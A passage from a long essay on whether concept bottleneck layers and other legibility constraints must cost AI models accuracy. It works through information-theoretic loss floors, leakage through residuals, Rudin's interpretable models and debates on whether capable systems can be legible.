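There is a similar result for BERT, a 2018 Google language model that learned by filling in missing words. Ian Tenney and colleagues probed its layers in 2019 and found that information about parts of speech was available earliest in the layers, followed by sentence structure, then the roles of the people and things in a sentence, and then which words refer to the same thing. Engineers had long built language software as a pipeline with much the same stages and order. This is less surprising than the chess result, because BERT learned from human writing, which already has this grammatical structure.

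A traditional language-processing pipeline often had to decide whether "book" was a noun or a verb before it analysed the sentence, and an early mistake spread to every later stage. Tenney and colleagues found cases where BERT's later layers revised an early guess once the rest of the sentence had made the meaning clear. The pipeline engineers had identified reasonable concepts, but much of their trouble came from forcing a firm decision at each stage. The comparison therefore supports letting a concept layer keep its named concepts and pass on degrees of confidence.

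### Sutton on language models and learning from experience

Patel reminded Sutton in September 2025 that people use his essay to justify ever larger language models. Sutton was not convinced that these models follow his lesson. He said they use enormous computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models will be another case of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive example, because learning from the internet made them so capable, and a negative one, because the internet is finite. He called extending it with synthetic data a "big mistake", arguing that any program people write to generate data describes a much smaller world than the real one. At MIT that May he said that "we just have to see" whether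 something replaces language models.

The strongest systems in late 2026 are still language models, but their developers also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, which blurs the contrast between language models and systems that learn from experience. In a speech covered by The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said language models alone lack the evaluation, but he counted Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of "true discovery". He also included AlphaFold, despite its hand-designed geometry.

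The consequences for human vocabularies are clearest in Silver and Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million of its own. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect machines to find more efficient ones. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People had to run experiments and revise their principles to get past each way of thinking. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human modes of thought may also make AI systems harder to interpret.

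The history of discarded scientific ideas is a strong argument against fixing a list of concepts permanently. But the scientists who replaced those ideas also used named concepts. They invented new ones, such as "field" and "gene", and taught them to other people. The objection is much weaker against a concept layer whose list people can revise, provided that they can keep up with the model.

People would find it difficult to keep up with the kind of agent Sutton now wants to build. In his proposed design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), an agent makes its own concepts while in use. Sutton illustrated the idea at MIT with a video of a baby playing with toys. If the baby notices a sound, it can set itself the problem of reproducing it, learn how, and remember what to expect when it does. An OaK agent would repeat these steps for each feature of the world it picks out, and build further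 features from the earlier ones. People could try to name the features afterwards, but they would have to check the names again whenever the agent changed the underlying features. Sutton has no large-scale version yet, because OaK depends on neural networks that can keep learning without losing what they already know.

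## Theory: when a fixed set of concepts must cost accuracy

The case histories could not separate the effect of named concepts from the effects of more data, more computation and better learning methods. Information theory can isolate the effect of the concepts because it gives the best prediction any method could make from a given set of them. It also makes premise 2 precise by showing that whether fixed content stops a system from using extra computation depends on what the list of concepts leaves out.

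### The cost of a closed layer

The calculation measures error by log loss. A model's loss on one example is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for ½ and two bits for ¼. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason for choosing this measure. It defines the value of a piece of information as how far that information lowers the best achievable loss, and requires that simplifying the description of the thing to predict never raises this value. With three or more possible answers, only the value that log loss gives meets the requirement, apart from a choice of units.

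Write *Y* for the answer, *X* for the input, and *C* for the concept values that the model computes from *X*.

1. The best predictor with access to the whole input gives each answer its true probability given *X*. Its average loss is *H*(*Y*|*X*), the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain someone who knows *X* still is about *Y*. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) includes a short proof.
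2. In the same way, the best predictor with access only to the concepts has an average loss of *H*(*Y*|*C*).
3. The concepts come from the input, so someone who knows *X* learns nothing more from *C*. Therefore *H*(*Y*|*X*,*C*) = *H*(*Y*|*X*).
4. The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*;*X*|*C*) is the drop in uncertainty about *Y* when someone who knows *C* also learns *X*. It equals *H*(*Y*|*C*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*,*C*).
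5. Substituting step 3 into step 4 and rearranging gives

*H*(*Y*|*C*) = *H*(*Y*|*X*) + *I*(*Y*;*X*|*C*).

The last term is the information about the answer that the input contains but the closed layer's concepts leave out. It is never negative.

Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common species, and every photograph is clear enough to identify the species, so *H*(*Y*|*X*) is zero. If the only concept is "black wings", and two of the species have them, the best predictor is left with two equally likely species and a loss of one bit. Adding "cone-shaped beak" reduces the loss to zero if it separates the species within each pair.

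Real predictors are not the best possible. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, studied how to choose a few useful measurements from a large set, and they split the loss into three parts. Applied to concepts, their result is

loss = misfit + *I*(*Y*;*X*|*C*) + *H*(*Y*|*X*).

The misfit is the extra loss from using *C* badly, and more data and computation can shrink it. They cannot shrink the second part, which depends only on the concepts, or the third, which depends only on the task. The loss of a closed layer with an incomplete list of concepts therefore cannot fall below a fixed level.

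A representation that doesn't fit the program reading it can look as if it is missing information. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives an example in which the answer is a pair of coin flips. A representation that keeps only the first flip has permanently lost one bit. One that keeps both flips in reverse order has lost no information, but a program written for the original order will do badly with it.

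Using a fixed set of concepts loses no accuracy when the concepts predict every answer exactly as well as the full input does. In a bird photograph, for example, they can leave out the branch under the bird if it doesn't help identify the species. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this condition the Markovian assumption. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, use the same condition in their account of when people can check a model's reasoning from its concepts alone.

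*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists used in practice are usually incomplete, because nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. The paper treats the lower accuracy of label-free models as a sign that their lists are incomplete too.

The result assumes that the concepts come from the input. If a radiologist corrects a score by hand using something that the X-ray doesn't show, the loss can fall below *H*(*Y*|*X*). Also, *C* in the formula stands for the numbers that reach the second half of the model, and these can carry information that their labels don't describe. Havasi and colleagues describe a model with only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the first half scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the second half can distinguish the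 animals by comparing the two scores.

This is called leakage, and researchers have since measured it in many concept layers. It lowers the floor, but it also makes the scores measure something other than the concepts they are named after. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that ordinary training does nothing to prevent leakage, and adds a penalty on any information a unit carries beyond its own concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead limits the total information that flows from the input into the concepts. A simpler remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. The floor applies in full only to layers that are closed in this strict sense.

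### How complete a list of concepts is

Havasi and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain:

completeness = *I*(*Y*;*C*) / *I*(*Y*;*C*,*X*).

Completeness is the information the concepts provide about the answer, divided by the information the concepts and the input provide about it together. For the four species, "black wings" alone provides one of the two bits, so its completeness is 0.5.

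An earlier score, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), uses accuracy instead. It divides the best accuracy achievable from the concepts by the full model's accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. With accuracies of 10% for guessing, 55% at best from the concepts and 70% for the full model, the score is 45/60, or 0.75.

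The two measures can give different results. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, the concepts always give the likelier answer a probability of 80%, while the full photograph would change this to 90% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half. The best guess never changes, so accuracy is 80% either way and the accuracy-based score is a perfect 1. But the concepts contain only about 86% of the photograph's information about the answer, and using them alone raises the log loss by 0.05 bits. An incomplete list always raises log loss, but does not necessarily lower accuracy. A doctor deciding whether to order another test may still care about the difference between 70% and 90%.

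Completeness also doesn't grow steadily as concepts are added. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each concept is an independent coin flip, and the answer depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. Someone who knows every flip except one can still only guess, so the completeness score stays at 0 until the last concept is added, then jumps to 1.

Missing concepts matter less when the named ones can stand in for them. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, worked out the best possible accuracy for a simple case, a yes-or-no answer that depends on a weighted sum of concepts with bell-shaped distributions:

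accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(*S*/*N*).

*S* is the strength of the signal in the named concepts, including what can be inferred from them about the missing ones. *N* is the strength of everything else that affects the answer, including noise. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two equally variable quantities add up to more than zero, and the layer names only the first. An unconstrained model could always be right. If the quantities are unrelated, *S* equals *N* and the closed layer can reach 75%. With a correlation of 0.5 it can reach 83%, and with a correlation of −0.5 only 67%, because a high value of the named quantity then suggests a low value of the missing one.

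The same researchers trained models on 600 artificial datasets. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concepts' correlations worked against the named ones, while unconstrained networks were about equally accurate whether the correlations helped or hurt. So a designer can't tell how much an omission will reduce accuracy from the omitted concept alone. Leaving "yellow breast" off the list does little harm if yellow breasts nearly always come with black wings and cone-shaped beaks.

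### Two loss curves that cross

A model with a loss floor can still be the better model for a long time. Let *F* be the computation used in training, in some convenient unit, and suppose that two models improve with it as follows:

unconstrained loss = 1.0 + 2*F*<sup>−1/4</sup>

constrained loss = 1.2 + *F*<sup>−1/4</sup>

The numbers are invented, but each corresponds to a part of the loss described above. The 1.0 is the uncertainty that remains given the whole input. The extra 0.2 is the information the named concepts leave out. The terms with *F* are the misfit, which is half as large for the constrained model because its concept labels provide information that the other model must learn from answers alone.

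| Computation | Unconstrained loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 625 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With 16 units of computation, a researcher would be right to choose the concept layer. At 625 units the layer makes no difference, and at 10,000 it makes the system perform worse. No amount of computation gets the constrained model down to 1.2, which the unconstrained model reaches with 10,000 units. Sutton describes this pattern, and here it arises even without researchers' habits contributing to it.

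The date of the crossing depends heavily on how much the list omits. The curves meet where *F*<sup>−1/4</sup> equals the missing information, so they never meet if that gap is zero. A gap of 0.2 puts the crossing at *F* = (1/0.2)<sup>4</sup> = 625, and a gap of 0.02 puts it at 6.25 million, ten thousand times higher. If the price of computation halves every two years, a team on a fixed budget would wait about 27 years longer with the smaller gap for the unconstrained model to catch up.

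This may be why phonemes lasted so much longer in speech recognition than Farhadi's 64 attributes did in vision. Nobody measured the missing information in either case, so the formula can't confirm this explanation. But it shows that "built-in knowledge loses eventually" can be true of two systems and matter in practice for only one.

### Three shapes of cost

A constraint can hurt performance without creating a loss floor. It could multiply the computation needed for any given result by a fixed factor, or slow the rate at which the model improves. To compare these effects, we can use the same unconstrained model as before and drop the head start from concept labels.

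| Shape of cost | Constrained loss | Gap in loss at *F* = 10,000 | Computation multiple | Gap in loss at *F* = 100 million | Computation multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss floor | 1.2 + 2*F*<sup>−1/4</sup> | 0.20 | 16 | 0.20 | 14,641 |
| Constant multiple | 1.0 + 4*F*<sup>−1/4</sup> | 0.20 | 16 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Slower improvement | 1.0 + 2*F*<sup>−1/5</sup> | 0.12 | 6 | 0.03 | 40 |

The gap compares the two models at equal computation. The multiple is the computation the constrained model has used divided by the computation an unconstrained model would need to reach the same loss.

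With a loss floor, the gap stays at 0.20 while the multiple grows from 16 to 14,641, because the same reduction in loss takes more computation as a model improves. The unconstrained model needs 16 times as much computation to go from a loss of 1.4 to 1.2, and 14,641 times as much to go from 1.22 to 1.02, although both reductions are 0.20. A graph of loss against computation would show two curves a constant distance apart, and a reader could easily conclude that the multiple is constant too.

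A constant multiple is much less harmful. If the price of computation halves every two years, a constrained model that needs 16 times as much computation stays eight years behind its rival. That is a long time in a competitive market, but the constrained model eventually reaches any loss its rival has reached. Slower improvement falls between the other two cases. The constrained model can still reach any loss above 1.0, but the multiple of computation it needs to match its rival grows with scale, even while the gap in loss shrinks.

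A loss floor and a constant multiple look identical in the table at 10,000 units. An experiment at one size therefore can't distinguish them, and even two may not be enough if the sizes are close.

Information theory predicts only the loss floor, and only when the layer is strictly closed and its list of concepts is incomplete. Whether a concept layer also multiplies the compute needed for training or slows improvement depends on how networks learn, so researchers have to measure it. The floor also depends on which concepts are in the list. In the example, adding a concept that supplies half of the missing information lowers the floor from 1.2 to 1.1.

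Even a complete list of concepts can also leave a floor on error if the step from concepts to answer is too simple. Designers often restrict that step to a weighted sum to keep it readable. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. Allowing a more flexible step from concepts to answer would fix this, as would adding concepts such as "the first but not the second".

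### What an open layer changes

An open layer removes the information loss by passing on a residual. Write *h* for the network's internal state at the layer, which is a list of numbers, and *ĥ* for the part of it that the concept scores can rebuild. The residual is the rest:

*r* = *h* − *ĥ*, so *ĥ* + *r* = *h*.

If the internal state is (3, 4) and the named concepts account for (3, 0), the residual is (0, 4), and adding the two gives (3, 4) again. The rest of the network receives the same input as it would without the layer, so it can give the same answers.

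This works no matter how bad the list of concepts is. A bird model with the single concept "has feet" would lose nothing either, because the residual would carry everything else. Recovering the full internal state is therefore not evidence that the concepts contributed to the answer.

Writing *R* for the residual, the best achievable loss with an open layer is

*H*(*Y*|*C*,*R*) = *H*(*Y*|*X*) + *I*(*Y*;*X*|*C*) − *I*(*Y*;*R*|*C*).

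The new term, *I*(*Y*;*R*|*C*), is the information about the answer that the residual adds to the concepts. If it is zero, the layer is effectively closed and suffers the full loss from its incomplete list. If it equals *I*(*Y*;*X*|*C*), there is no loss, but all of the missing information reaches the answer through the unnamed residual. Between these extremes, any information a designer recovers comes through the residual. No training method can avoid this tradeoff for a given list of concepts, and only a better list reduces both the loss and the need for a residual.

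The equation gives the minimum that a model must take from the residual to reach a given loss. A trained model may take far more. The residual can contain a second, unnamed copy of the beak's shape, and the rest of the network can use that copy instead of the concept score. If it does, correcting the score won't change the answer.

Completeness scores do not detect this. Debot and Marra describe a model that has a completeness of 1 because its named concepts contain everything relevant, but its final step gives them all a weight of zero and relies on one unnamed unit. They also found that models in real training runs used the unnamed channel heavily even where it was unnecessary. In one task, models had to add two handwritten digits and had the digits as concepts, yet those trained only for accuracy still relied on the channel.

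### Between closed and open

Most designs between the two ends are meant to keep a model from using the residual more than necessary. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tested the simplest idea, leaving a spare unit in the layer to see whether it would learn a concept the researchers had deliberately omitted. The results led the researchers to doubt that such models are interpretable at all when the list of concepts is incomplete. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tried to keep information about the named concepts out of the residual, so that it wouldn't hold a second copy of a concept such as the beak. But Debot and Marra point out that information unrelated to any named concept can still pass through the residual freely.

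Their own method measures how often the residual decides the answer by replacing it with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counting how many answers stay the same. The percentage that do is the model's "sidechannel independence score". During training they add a penalty, whose strength the designer can choose, for any difference between the predictions with and without the residual. In one test, models judged whether a celebrity looked young. The best model with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time and the best without it 84.94%, but the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "grey hair". Much of the unpenalized model's reliance on the residual was evidently avoidable.

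A cruder method is to switch the residual off at random during training, so that the model learns to work without it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that how often to do this depends on the list of concepts. When the method was used lightly, models stopped relying mainly on their concepts once the researchers had removed about 40% of the concepts. Havasi and colleagues let the user include the residual when accuracy matters most and exclude it when the concepts must explain the whole answer. Excluding it brings back the closed layer's full loss of accuracy, and experiments are needed to measure that loss in a trained language model.

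Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the residual and asks how people could still correct the model. He sets two conditions. "Sufficiency" means the residual supplies all the information the named concepts lack. "Localization" means everything useful about a concept sits in the part of the layer that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage both, he replaces the concept scores with the right values during training and penalises the model if it still gets the answer wrong.

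He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A closed model identified 47.6% of the birds, and an open one with 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%. The open model also improved when people corrected its concepts. It apparently learned to use the named concepts much as a closed model does. On average, 4.3 of the five units that mattered most for each species were the same in both models, about as many as two closed models shared with each other. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

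Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nobody has a good reason to prefer the closed model, since at best it explains the same part of the answer and is far less accurate. That is persuasive if the aim is to let an expert correct mistakes, but less so if the aim is to rule out, for example, that a loan-approval model uses an applicant's race. The open model gained its extra accuracy through unnamed units, and a person reading its 22 concepts can't tell what those units responded to.

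## The argument that constraints for legibility are a different case

Deep Blue's team wrote its rook tables to win chess games, so the tables were no longer useful once programs could win more games without them. A lender that restricts a loan model so that an auditor can rule out the use of race has a different purpose. The main defence of concept layers relies on this difference. If this defence succeeds, premise 3 of the case against concept layers fails, because a concept layer is then not the same kind of content as the hand-written knowledge in the systems that lost.

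### Priors and requirements

A prior is an assumption about the world that the designer expects to help the system learn, and if performance suffers, the assumption has failed. A legibility constraint is a requirement, and the designer may accept in advance that it will reduce performance. Secure engineering has many such requirements. For example, a programming language that checks every memory access makes programs somewhat slower but prevents a common class of security holes. If unchecked code runs 10% faster, the engineer has learned how much the checks slow the program, but this doesn't make them a mistake.

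Applied to the bitter lesson, the argument has five steps:

1. The builders in Sutton's history added human knowledge because they expected it to improve performance.
2. When a system without that knowledge performed better, the knowledge had failed at its purpose.
3. A designer adds a legibility constraint so that people can check the system.
4. When a system without the constraint performs better, the difference is therefore only the constraint's price.
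5. Some users have good reason to pay it.

The argument's first step is consistent with the historical record. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes decisions, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. A single mistake matters little in these tasks, but even one false alarm may be too many in a high-stakes decision. Chess and ImageNet are also low-stakes, so Sutton's cases come from fields where few people had a reason to accept constraints for the sake of legibility.

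The third step is less secure, because one restriction can serve both purposes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes interpretable models as restricted in form, and her examples include models constrained to fit known facts about their field. Suppose a bank requires that, all else being equal, a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk of default. The rule makes the model easier to explain to a rejected applicant, but it also builds in an assumption about borrowers that may be wrong. If some high earners do default more often, the rule makes the model less accurate, whatever the bank's reason for adopting it.

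The same is true of a closed layer. A list of 112 bird attributes omits just as much when the designer wants an audit as when the designer wants accuracy. A good purpose can justify losing this information, but it is no reason to expect the loss to be small.

The fifth step also has to stay true as models improve. A hospital might accept two more wrong diagnoses in a thousand for a model that its doctors can check, but refuse if the gap grew to fifty. Even a hospital that would accept the gap may not find such a model if developers who skip the constraint take the rest of the market. Security engineers faced the same problem with encrypted web traffic, which became normal only after the necessary certificates became free and browsers began to warn people about sites without them. A legibility constraint that sacrifices more accuracy as models improve would probably need a law, or customers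 who insist on it.

### Restricting form and restricting content

Some legibility constraints restrict only the form of a model's internal steps, while a list of concepts also restricts what those steps can be about.

| Restriction | What people fix | What training still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Most connections or units must be zero | What each remaining unit stands for |
| Linear readout | The answer is a weighted sum of the units | What the units stand for, and their weights |
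| Readable text | The intermediate steps are in a human language | What the steps say |
| Fixed list of concepts | What each unit is supposed to stand for | How to detect each concept, and its weight |

Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex applies most directly to the last row. The other three are closer to convolution, since they don't require anyone to list what the world contains. If a bird model needs the yellow breast to identify a goldfinch, a sparse network can give that feature a unit, but a network with a fixed list that omits it can't. But people then have to work out what each unit in the sparse network means, and some units may not match any concept they have.

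Restricting form can still make training much less efficient. In the online discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, one participant says that a little sparsity leaves the network about as messy as before, while enough to be useful makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. If the price of computation halves every two years, a team on a fixed budget would wait 13 to 20 years to make up the difference. A researcher who had worked on the sparse method replied that these figures were too pessimistic, because the team had only tried to make the method work, not to make it efficient. The researcher doubted that it would ever match the leading training methods, but thought that a readable network 100 times behind them would still be valuable to study. This is a reason to build legible models for research, but much less reason to expect anyone to deploy them.

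The participant who described the dial also explained how a constraint could make a network legible without making it less capable. A constraint reduces capability only if it keeps the network from finding the categories that describe the world best. One that matched those categories would narrow the search, making the network both easier to read and more capable. Symmetries in physics come close to this. Developers with no interest in legibility would adopt such a constraint too, but for most subjects nobody knows the right categories beforehand.

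Content restrictions are also hard to enforce. Goodfire describes training a model on text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. Engineers can try to prevent the second effect by finding the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to pirate speech and removing it from every training update. This fails because the model learns another way to represent the style. Leakage in concept layers may have a similar cause, since training rewards the model for carrying useful information that the named concepts leave out.

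### Rudin's case that legibility can be free

Rudin calls the trade-off between legibility and accuracy a myth, at least as a general rule. She says that in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, she has not found a high-stakes problem that required a black-box model.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a model from CORELS, an algorithm that learns short lists of rules. The CORELS model predicts an arrest within two years for

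- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, both models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

These rules look like MYCIN's, but nobody wrote them. CORELS searches all possible rule lists for the one that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

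λ is a penalty for each rule, set in advance to keep the list legible. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of 3 rules is wrong in 34% of cases and a list of 12 rules in 30%. With the penalty included, their totals are 0.37 and 0.42, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list even though it is four percentage points less accurate. The search is hard in principle, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS finish it in under a minute on the Florida data.

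Matching COMPAS doesn't prove that three rules can match the best learned model. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without any standard machine learning, and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from studies she cites in which ordinary and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

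Legibility can also improve a system in ways that a test on fixed data doesn't measure. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. Different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the records and correcting them. A short model also leaves fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three.

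Rudin also offers a general reason why accurate, readable models might be common. She calls the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For a small margin ε, it contains every model *f* with

error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε.

Because data are finite, many different models can fall inside the margin. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone typically moves a measured score by about 1.4 points, so a model that scores 70% may not really be worse than one that scores 71%. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

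A large set of similarly accurate models probably contains a readable one, but even a set of millions might not. Rudin presents the idea as a theory that would explain her experience. More data can shrink the set. With a million test cases, chance moves a model's accuracy score by only about 0.05 percentage points, so a one-point disadvantage would be obvious. The argument is therefore strongest where data are scarce or outcomes are noisy, and weakest where developers have the enormous datasets that helped general methods succeed in Sutton's examples.

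A simpler reason Rudin's examples don't transfer easily to photographs or text is that her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and prior offences. Those columns are already named concepts, so a closed layer made of all of them would contain the whole input and lose no information. A photograph has no such columns, so people have to decide what to name.

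For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with examples. During training, it selects typical patches for each species from the training photographs. To classify a new bird, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble those patches and adds up the weighted similarities. It might call a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers each resemble a patch from a known clay-coloured sparrow. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were made from. Their design requires them to classify by comparison but lets training select the patches, so this result is not evidence that a fixed list of concepts would reduce accuracy as little. A match between two throats also doesn't show whether the network compared their colour, their texture or the lighting.

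Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This would stop companies from selling secret models that are no more accurate than interpretable ones. But a developer whose black box was even slightly more accurate could still use it. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to also report how accurate interpretable methods are. This might do more in the long run, because it would show buyers and regulators the size of the gap in accuracy.

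### Whether a capable system could be legible at all

Rudin's models make narrow decisions. A system that can discuss any subject has to store an enormous amount of knowledge, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether anyone could have built it in a form people can read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, has long complained that modern AI consists of giant inscrutable matrices, meaning large tables of numbers that nobody understands.

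In a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes asks what the alternative would have been, using the fact that tyres are usually black as an example. If programmers had written that fact into the source code, they would have had to write down everything else too, with all the exceptions, and the code would have become horribly complicated. Cyc is the obvious precedent. Otherwise, the code must describe an algorithm that learns the fact itself. That algorithm could be short and readable, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too.

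One answer comes from computer security, where engineers restrict how they build a product because securing an arbitrary one afterwards is much harder. For example, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will finish, but anyone can tell that a program will finish if every loop in it runs a fixed number of times. On this view, researchers should look for training methods that produce only systems they can check, instead of training a network by any means and trying to understand it later.

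This is a good argument for restrictions on form, but it doesn't remove Byrnes's difficulty. The fixed-loop rule guarantees one property of a program, but the program can still be a million lines long. Likewise, a training method might guarantee that a network has some useful property, but the network's knowledge of tyres, and of everything else, could still be too large for anyone to read.

Wyeth argues that even a simple learner ends up complex. He cites a theorem by Shane Legg, which measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. The central idea fits in a few lines:

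1. Take any program that guesses the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones.
2. Build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its guess, so that it is wrong every time.
3. A program that produces this sequence needs only a copy of the guesser and an instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is barely more complex than the guesser.
4. Every guesser therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity. One that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

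Wyeth sees the same pattern in language models. The procedure for training a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained model is highly complicated. He adds that perfectly compressed data look like random noise, so a system that compresses its knowledge well may look like noise from outside. He calls his essay intuitive speculation, and he still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to somewhat more elegant and safer algorithms.

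Legg's theorem sets a minimum length, but something long can still be readable. A reader can look up tyres in an encyclopedia without understanding the rest of it. A designer also doesn't have to compress knowledge as tightly as possible. A readable model might store the same facts in more space and use more computation, and the question would again be how much extra space and computation legibility requires. The theorem is still a reason to doubt that one person could hold a complete explanation of a very capable system in mind.

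John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), questions whether the supposedly readable alternatives to deep learning are readable. His example is a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The labels make the diagram seem easy to understand, but the calculations don't use them. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings leaves the model working exactly as before, though a reader can no longer tell what it is about. For Wentworth, interpretability means finding out what a model's internal parts correspond to in the world, and labelling a part doesn't establish that.

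A unit labelled "cone-shaped beak" in a concept layer might respond to yellow feathers instead. But training a concept bottleneck model pushes the unit to agree with people's labels, and researchers can test that agreement on new labelled photographs. It may still fail where they have no labelled examples.

Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title went too far. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is easy to understand. Tidier models therefore have an advantage on small problems, but it could disappear for the systems people worry about most.

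*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by a writer who uses the name 1a3orn, argues that any model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand, whatever it was made of, because human writing covers everything that exists and much that doesn't. 1a3orn considers matrices the easiest to study of the known ways to build general intelligence. Researchers can copy a network, stop it at any step and read every number, none of which they can do with a brain. They have also edited a language model so that its answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. 1a3orn's prediction that no other design would be simpler is untested, because nobody has built a rival of the same ability.

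Nick Cammarata of Goodfire goes further and argues that ordinary networks are already mostly legible. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of the neuron responses have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He also retrained an early image network with architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep networks learn. With the same size and training data, the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

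If the image result holds more widely, better engineering produces some legibility as a byproduct, and the growing penalty in premise 4 is not inevitable. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* is right to call the work controversial. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also only a start on explaining how billions of connections produce an answer. And if unconstrained networks are this readable, developers have less reason to add a concept layer.

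Some participants in the dispute suggest that people could accept a system with an unreadable model of the world if they could read its goals, which might be far simpler. A delivery robot may need millions of details about roads, but its goals could include a short rule against blocking ambulances.

In current language models, knowledge and decision-making are mixed together in the same weights, and nobody knows how to separate a list of goals from the rest. Even a separate goal would have to refer to something in the world model. If the robot's concept of an ambulance leaves out unmarked ones, it will block them while still following its rule. The proposal does reduce what a concept layer has to do, because people would need reliable names only for the concepts used in the goals. An open layer could leave everything else to the residual, but an auditor would then have to check that the residual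 couldn't override the goals.

### Scaling the interpreter

Another response is to leave the model unchanged and apply the bitter lesson to the tools used to interpret it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt replied that the pragmatic approach puts too little emphasis on how a network's parts combine, and that reverse-engineering whole networks might be impossible. He proposed training AI assistants to interpret networks.

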